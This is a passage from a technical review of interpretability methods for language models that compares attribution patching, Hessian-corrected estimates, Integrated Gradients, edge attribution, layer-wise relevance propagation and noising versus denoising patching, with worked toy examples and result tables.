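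The gradient did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. These tests concern how components are ranked, and Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

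They also give a way to bound the effect of any component that AtP* has missed:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of the rest and record each subset's effect.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
4. Find the smallest threshold for which a statistical test rules out, at the chosen confidence level, that any remaining component has an effect that large.

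Step 3 isolates a component's own effect only if effects roughly add. Suppose two components act like the inputs of the OR unit, with separate effects of 0 and a joint effect of 1. If each subset includes a component with probability 0.1, step 3 gives each an effect of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues derive the same pattern for a simple model of interactions, in which the bias is proportional to the probability of inclusion. Small subsets therefore keep the bias low, but the bound still depends on effects being roughly additive.

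### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang try to correct the estimate itself. They write its error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the numbers in a. The product δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If H changes smoothly along the way, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³ / 6, where L₃ limits how fast H can change. For small patches the curvature term therefore makes up nearly all of the error.

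The Hessian with respect to a long vector is too big to compute in full, but the correction requires only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives Hδ and takes one additional backward pass. Adding half of δᵀHδ to the original estimate gives the corrected one.

For large patches, a multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps. It recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each step and adds up the K corrected estimates. Using K steps divides the bound on the remainder by K² but takes about K times as much computation.

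Zhang and Wang tested both versions on attention heads, measuring effects on the log-probability of the correct token. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
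|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
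| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The gradient's errors for the heads that matter most are far above the median of about 5% for all heads. The five-step correction removes most of the error on IOI in three of the four models. On Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path. Five steps reduce the error to only about four percentage points below the gradient's.

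On factual recall the correction hardly helps, and curvature may not be the main cause of the remaining error. Integrated Gradients, a comparison method that averages gradients along the same path, comes within half a percentage point of the five-step result on each of the three smaller models. With enough steps, either method should reproduce the exact effect. Since their results are similar but still differ from the exact effect by 32% to 64%, both methods may be computing something other than what the exact patch measures, or their steps may be too coarse to capture an abrupt change. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, increasing the number of Integrated Gradients steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error.

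Errors in the gradient estimate can exclude an important head from a circuit. In GPT-2 small, exact patching gives head L4H11 an effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks the head 27th and leaves it out of a 26-head circuit. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, which ranks the head 12th and keeps it in the circuit.

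### Does the error come from the component or from the rest of the network?

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the network's response downstream, not from the non-linearity at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature for the correction gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

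This comparison leaves out a factor. If a neuron has pre-activation z and output f(z), the chain rule gives

second derivative of M with respect to z = M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²,

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature f″(z) enters multiplied by M′, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Zhang and Wang describe using f″(z) without this factor. The correlation could then be close to zero even if the first term, the local one, caused all of the error.

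Their other results suggest that the local term matters a lot for neurons. An exact patch has the same effect just before or just after the activation function, but the gradient estimate changes. In Pythia-2.8B, its median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it, so most of the earlier estimate's error came from the neuron's own non-linearity. The conclusion is safer for attention heads, because a head's output goes straight into a sum and all the curvature must come later.

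A researcher can avoid much of the local error by choosing where to take the gradient. Kramár and colleagues use neuron outputs for this reason, and their softmax repair serves the same purpose for queries and keys. Zhang and Wang report that their correction beats AtP*, but they compared the two on head outputs and neurons, where the softmax repair does not apply. They also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, whereas the published version blocks gradients one layer at a time. Their comparison is therefore little evidence about AtP* as published.

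### Which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang turn the curvature term into a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A value near 1 means that the correction could double the estimate or cancel it. L4H11 has a score of 1.32. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, however, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches.

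They propose computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, they report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, so once it has been computed, the one-step correction requires no extra computation. Flagging can save compute only if it is used to choose which components get the more compute-intensive multi-step correction or an exact patch.

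### Where the second-order correction fails

The bound on the remainder assumes that the second derivatives change smoothly. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ at three points along each patch, and the resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, the second derivatives changed fastest in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was more than ten times that of the middle layers.

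A gradient's prediction can be inaccurate for a large patch even when the function is smooth. In the saturated attention example, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02, and the one-step correction raises this only to 0.10. Using five steps gives a prediction of 0.92, because some of them start on the steep part of the curve.

The second-order correction can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a patch raises the pre-activation of a GELU neuron from −3 to 2, which raises its output by 1.96. At −3, GELU slopes slightly downwards and curves downwards. The gradient therefore predicts a change of −0.06, and the correction moves the estimate to −0.45, which is further from the true change.

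With ReLU, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. If a patch raises z from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2, but the slope and curvature at the starting point are both zero, so the one-step estimate is zero even with the curvature correction. Five steps give 1.8, because three of them start above the threshold, where the slope is 1. This improvement comes entirely from recomputing the gradient, since the curvature term is zero at every step. All the models in Zhang and Wang's tests use smooth activation functions, so their results don't show how well the method works on networks with ReLU.

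Cost is a more practical difficulty. Zhang and Wang describe getting the corrections for all components from a single Hessian-vector product. If δ contains the changes to all the components at once, however, component i's part of δᵀHδ is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over all other components j.

The first term is the correction for patching i alone. The other terms are interactions, which are not part of a single-component effect, and one product can't separate them from the first term. Isolating the first term exactly takes a separate product for each component, so an exact patch is better, since it needs only a forward pass and has no error to correct.

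### Learning the error from a few exact patches

A later study with two of the same researchers, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), takes this alternative. It builds on patterns in the gradient's errors. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Across prompts for one task, the errors for a given component tend to be similar.

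For a single prompt, their method works on one MLP layer at a time, with a budget of 256 exact patches:

1. Estimate the effects of all the layer's neurons with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and patch 64 neurons spread evenly over the groups.
3. Take the median error of these 64 and add it to the estimate for every neuron without an exact measurement.
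4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The baseline uses the same computing time to run exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. Compared with this baseline, the method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample in step 2 has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

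The gradient was already accurate in this setting. Its errors in Gemma-2-9B added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects, and the method reduced this to 0.7% to 1.2%. The gradient's accuracy here agrees with Nanda's finding that it predicts the effects of small patches better, since a single neuron is a very small part of such a model.

The Hessian-vector correction performed poorly in the same experiments. On IOI, the five-step version took 169 seconds per layer for 256 neurons and left an error of 1.31%, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. The new method took 2.7 seconds and left an error of 0.95%.

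To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used each head's average error to correct its estimates on new prompts. On factual recall, where the second-order correction had little effect, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. On each prompt they had mainly measured the heads with large estimates, and a head's errors on those prompts may not represent its errors in general. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves more computation than the exact measurements require after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

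### Joint effects

All these methods estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Even if every estimate were exact, their sum could be far from the joint effect. For the gated neuron discussed earlier, which multiplies two factors, the separate effects were 3 and 4 but the joint effect was 5. The neuron's output is linear in each factor separately, so the gradient gives both single effects exactly, and the second-order correction for each is zero. The difference of −2 between the joint effect and the sum comes from the mixed second derivative, which appears in neither single effect.

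Such mixed terms can be larger than the terms that the correction adds. Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the square root of the sum of the squares of its mixed terms with other heads. For Qwen3-8B on IOI, the median ratio of mixed terms to own curvature rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77.2 among all 1,152.

More accurate scores for single components often lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang built circuits from corrected scores for the connections between components and tested them on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. In five of six settings, the five-step correction did better than the plain gradient on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where the correction had cut the error for the top five heads from 16.53% to 6.58%, but circuits chosen by the size of the corrected scores matched the full model's behaviour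 less closely. Their deviation was 0.054, compared with 0.045 for the plain gradient, on a scale where 0 is ideal.

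## Do averaged gradients or changed backward rules share credit better?

Attribution patching gives every component a score from a single gradient. Two other families of methods also produce a list of scores to be read as shares of credit, but compute them differently. One family averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. The other makes a single backward pass but changes how credit passes through some of the network's operations.

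Most of these methods are designed to produce scores that sum to the total change in the output. When parts interact, their separate effects don't sum to their joint effect, so no list of scores can both equal the separate effects and sum to the total. The better method therefore depends on what the scores are for.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients as a way to divide a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For images, the baseline is usually a black image. The score of input i is

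IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In other words, the score is the change in input i times the average slope of F along the straight line between the two. In practice one averages the gradient at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral.

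Averaging the gradients deals with saturation. The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient gives x no credit for the output. From x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, which equals the change in F.

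Integrated Gradients scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. The proof takes three steps:

1. Define g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (x_i − x′_i) ∂F/∂x_i.
3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the scores.

The AND and OR units from the first section show a drawback of completeness. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, a = b = α along the path. The slope with respect to either input is 0 until α reaches ½ and 1 afterwards for the AND unit, and 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards for the OR unit.

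| Unit | Effect of removing one input from (1, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1) | Integrated Gradients score of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The scores sum to 1 in both units, as they should, but they are the same for AND as for OR, so they don't distinguish a unit that needs both inputs from one that needs only one. Each score is the effect of removing the input plus half of the interaction, and the interaction is −1 for AND and +1 for OR. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

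### Axioms, paths and baselines

The argument for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms, which are properties that any fair division of credit arguably should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one place and the outputs differ, that place gets a non-zero score. An input on which F does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
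- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness: the scores sum to the change in output.
- Symmetry: two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Integrating the gradient along any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input satisfies the first four properties. The straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. If a path through the AND unit raises a to 1 before it raises b, b gets all the credit. On the OR unit, the same path gives all the credit to a.

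Averages over several paths can satisfy all five axioms too. One such average, taken over every possible order of changing the inputs one at a time, gives the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole change in output, while the Shapley values credit each input with ½. They call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". But a score of zero for x₂ is misleading to someone who wants to know which inputs matter, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every proof singling out Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

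The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the AND unit is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), b gets a score of 1 and a gets 0, because only b has changed. In circuit studies the baseline is the corrupted prompt, so the scores describe the difference between two particular prompts.

### Averaged gradients for circuit edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. Their version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient:

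1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings in m different proportions. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.
3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate.
4. Average the gradients at each component's input, and take the dot product with the change in each earlier component's output.

EAP-IG's gradients take about five times as much computation as EAP's, regardless of the number of edges. Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and original output distributions as its metric. On the clean prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

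Completeness carries over only in part. The proof requires the scored quantity to move in a straight line along the path. Token embeddings do, but the output of a later head may not. With enough steps, the scores of the edges that leave the embeddings therefore sum to the total change, but the scores of edges between later components need not. The blended embeddings also don't correspond to any actual text, so some of the averaged gradients describe the model on inputs it never receives in practice.

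Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by building circuits of up to 2,000 edges for six tasks and setting all other edges to their corrupted values. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the clean prompt and 0 means it matches the full model on the corrupted prompt. For comparison, they built circuits from exact patches of single edges.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Circuits from exact patches |
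|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at about 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Similar, both above 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | About 0.1 higher for small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Country of a given capital | At least 0.2 higher | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | Much higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoid EAP's failure |
| Naming a word's category | Much higher; with KL, 1.0 at 2,000 edges, against about 0.5 for EAP | Below EAP-IG with KL |

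EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task when both used the task's own metric. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, and the circuit doesn't work without that edge.

EAP-IG's errors in estimating the exact patching effects were not consistently smaller than EAP's, though greater accuracy is the reason one might expect it to do better. Its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's. However, its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, and it identified more of the 50 or so most important edges.

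The exact scores did not always produce the best circuit. An exact patch changes one edge while all the others keep their clean values, whereas the faithfulness test corrupts tens of thousands of edges at once. A gradient averaged over blends partly reflects how the model behaves when much of it is corrupted, which may be why it can yield a better set of edges.

The intermediate blends seem to contribute little, because averaging two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. For the AND and OR units, the two-gradient average is exactly right because the slopes at the two ends are 0 and 1. The average equals the full integral whenever the slope changes at a constant rate along the path.

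*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model's gradients to avoid regions where the output is flat. The table compares the faithfulness of its circuits with that of circuits found by the two older methods.

| Task | Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.8% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| IOI | 3.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
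| Subject–verb agreement | 3.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Country–capital | 0.8% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| Country–capital | 3.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

On two of these three tasks, the new path helps most when the circuit is small. Its advantage over EAP-IG is usually smaller than EAP-IG's advantage over EAP, and EAP-IG is slightly ahead in the larger subject–verb circuit. These small differences may also depend on the setup. A 2026 variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues, which Zhang and Wang cite, found EAP-IG unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

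### Changing the backward rules

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive operations. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the derivative of an activation function with its average slope between the baseline and the actual input. For the earlier ReLU neuron, whose pre-activation goes from −1 to 2, this slope is 2/3. Multiplying the slope by the pre-activation's change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2, whereas the gradient gave 0.

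Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the value of the output as relevance and passes it backwards through the network. It divides each number's relevance among the numbers that produced it, and is designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions for transformers, AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The table includes the usual treatment of activation functions and normalisation.

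| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum |
| Activation function | The pre-activation gets all of the neuron's relevance |
| Normalisation | Hold the scale σ fixed and apply the linear rule |
| Attention weight × value | AttnLRP: half to each factor. CP-LRP: all to the value |
| Softmax | AttnLRP: a first-order approximation around the current scores. CP-LRP: nothing passes through |
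| Query × key | AttnLRP: half to each factor. CP-LRP: nothing reaches them |

For a linear layer with inputs x_i and weights W_ij, the rule is

R_i = sum over j of [x_i W_ij / (sum over k of x_k W_kj)] × R_j.

If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 3 and −2. If they contribute 3 and −2.9, it assigns them 30 and −29, because it divides by a sum close to zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to limit this, but the total relevance is then only approximately preserved.

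When a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times activation gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores sum to 12, twice the output. The half rule fixes this double count by splitting the output's relevance equally between the factors, so each gets 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores with a baseline of zero.

### Equal functions with unequal scores

Rules that work one operation at a time can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that produce the same output for every input:

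f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both functions. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. The outer ReLU's input at the baseline is below the threshold in f, so its average slope is ½, whereas in g it is exactly at the threshold and the slope is 1. Both sets of DeepLIFT scores sum to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem.

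You et al. proved that AttnLRP's rule for products has the same weakness. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which a network can compute as either (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃).

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Half rule, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
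| Half rule, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The half rule gives more credit to whichever of the three numbers enters last, although all three have the same role. You et al. tested this on two simplified attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The networks had no softmax, and in a real transformer the softmax prevents this reordering. The result is a reason not to treat the scores as facts about the function alone, but it does not show how large the distortion is in a language model.

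Implementation invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On these networks, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the exact effect of removing each pixel. AttnLRP's scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 for the two versions.

You et al. then tested the methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, with two collections of film reviews: single sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They first measured how well each method's scores correlated with the exact effect of removing each token. In a second test, they removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

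| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal of single tokens | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP correlates much better with exact removal on single sentences, although it ignores how tokens influence the attention weights. You et al. infer that the softmax rule is a major source of error. When several attention scores are large but similar, a first-order approximation can completely miss the effect of removing one of them. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

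On full reviews, both LRP versions rank tokens for cumulative removal far better than the exact effects of deleting each token alone. Full reviews often express the same opinion several times, so the effect of deleting one word may be a poor predictor of the effect of deleting many.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies LRP to internal components. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a component's activation by a backward signal, but it takes that signal from LRP rules instead of the gradient. LRP keeps the total constant for activations in a single run, but RelP uses the difference between two runs, so its scores need not sum to the change in the metric.

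Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran RelP and EAP-IG on the same six tasks and five models, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters each. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP layers. Their circuit for a task was the set of components selected on at least half of the prompts.

The two methods gave very different results. Their scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. To compare circuits, Li and Subramani divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap was 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task and 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

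Part of the difference arises because EAP-IG selects so many MLP layers, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. RelP's circuits are therefore somewhat more specific to their tasks, but neither method isolates the parts that only one task needs.

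### Softmax redistribution and GIM

Edin, Csordás and colleagues developed GIM to correct for softmax redistribution, the shift of attention that can make two copies of the same information both look unimportant. GIM removes the term responsible for this effect from the backward pass through the softmax.

The earlier attention example shows how this changes the scores. Three tokens have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the first two carry the same name. The gradient of the total weight on the name with respect to the first token's score is

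w₁ × (1 − total weight on the name),

where w₁ is the first token's weight. The subtraction accounts for redistribution. Here the factor in brackets is only 0.009, so the gradient is tiny. The table gives the score of one copy of the name under four methods, when the patch lowers its attention score from 4 to 0.

| Method | Score of one copy | Sum for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch of one copy | 0.009 | 0.017 |
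| Gradient | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Integrated Gradients, lowering both scores together | 0.162 | 0.324 |
| Gradient without the redistribution term | 1.98 | 3.96 |

The true joint effect is 0.324. Integrated Gradients divides it correctly between the two copies, but its score for one copy is 19 times the effect of patching that copy alone. Dropping the redistribution term makes both copies stand out in a ranking, which is useful for finding a circuit. But the resulting score of 1.98 is far too large as an estimate of either the joint effect or the effect of patching one copy, since an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

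Zhang and Wang's results for single heads are consistent with this. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, GIM's error was higher than plain attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error was 41.4% and attribution patching's was 44.1%. GIM also identified fewer of the most important heads. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

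In another comparison from the same paper, using 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. This measure covers more than the five strongest heads. GIM may correct many small underestimates while overestimating the effects of the heads that matter most.

Zhang and Wang note that GIM was built for edge-level faithfulness, which benchmarks such as MIB measure, so its errors on single heads do not show that it fails at that task. If both copies of the name fall outside the circuit, a faithfulness test replaces them together. A method that scores each copy near zero would leave both out, and the circuit would lose 0.324 of the attention to the name. Someone who plans to change just one head needs the 0.009 figure.

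Integrated Gradients gives different scores depending on which activations change along its path. If only one head's activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value, the integral equals the exact effect of patching that head. Zhang and Wang used this version as a baseline. With ten steps, it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 GPU-days per task, while exact patching needs only one forward pass per head. If all the components' activations move together, a few passes score every component, but each score includes a share of that component's interactions with the others.

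## Does intervening exactly avoid the problem?

Activation patching involves no approximation. The patched run is a real run of the network, so the change in the metric is exactly the change the patch causes. But the size of that change depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A researcher can patch a component while everything else processes either the clean prompt or the corrupted one, and the two exact measurements can differ completely.

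### Noising and denoising

Noising overwrites a component in the clean run with its value from the corrupted prompt, and the component's effect is the resulting fall in the metric. Denoising overwrites the component in the corrupted run with its clean value, and the effect is the resulting rise. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

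They illustrate the difference with AND and OR gates. The table applies both tests to the units from the first section, with a = b = 1 as the clean input and a = b = 0 as the corrupted one.

| Unit | Clean output | Corrupted output | Output after noising a | Noising effect | Output after denoising a | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
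| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising finds each input of the AND unit, because losing either one switches the unit off, but denoising misses both, because restoring one leaves the other at 0. For the OR unit, denoising finds both inputs and noising misses them. In a transformer, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves roughly like an AND unit, and two heads that can do the same job behave like an OR unit.

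In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in its second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is made of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer because that value already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring only the head is not enough because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted.

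Denoising therefore favours late components through which the whole signal passes. The tracing experiments behind ROME used denoising, so a high score for a middle layer means that the layer's clean output is enough to recover much of the answer, but the model might still produce the answer without that layer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching effect identifies only one sufficient way of changing the output, on average over a set of prompts. Other components may change it just as well, so the effect is not evidence of a unique mechanism. Saying that a component is necessary is a stronger claim, about what the model would have done without it on a specific input. The paper describes combining noising with denoising as one practical step towards supporting such claims.

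### Four runs and an interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues turn the disagreement between the two tests into a number. It requires the metric Y from four runs:

| Run | Component's value | Prompt for everything else | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(1,1) |
| Denoising | Clean | Corrupted | Y(1,0) |
| Noising | Corrupted | Clean | Y(0,1) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(0,0) |

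The two effects and their difference, which they call INT (for interaction), are

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

denoising effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

INT = noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

For an input of the AND unit, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. For an input of the OR unit, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the plain sum, it is 0. A positive INT means the component raises the metric more, or lowers it less, when the rest of the network is in its clean state.

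The whole difference between the two prompts also splits into parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = denoising effect + effect of the rest alone + INT,

where the effect of the rest alone is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). For the AND unit the first two terms are zero and INT makes up the entire difference. Epidemiologists use the same decomposition. In one study that Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite, drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so alcohol had no single effect that was independent of age.

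INT subtracts in the opposite order from the interaction between the inputs in the first section, which was −1 for AND and +1 for OR. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also use that interaction, which they call the cross-interaction, for components that they patch together. The cross-interaction is a component's effect once another component has been ablated, minus its effect in the clean run. INT is a component's effect with the rest clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted. An AND relationship therefore gives a positive INT and a negative cross-interaction.

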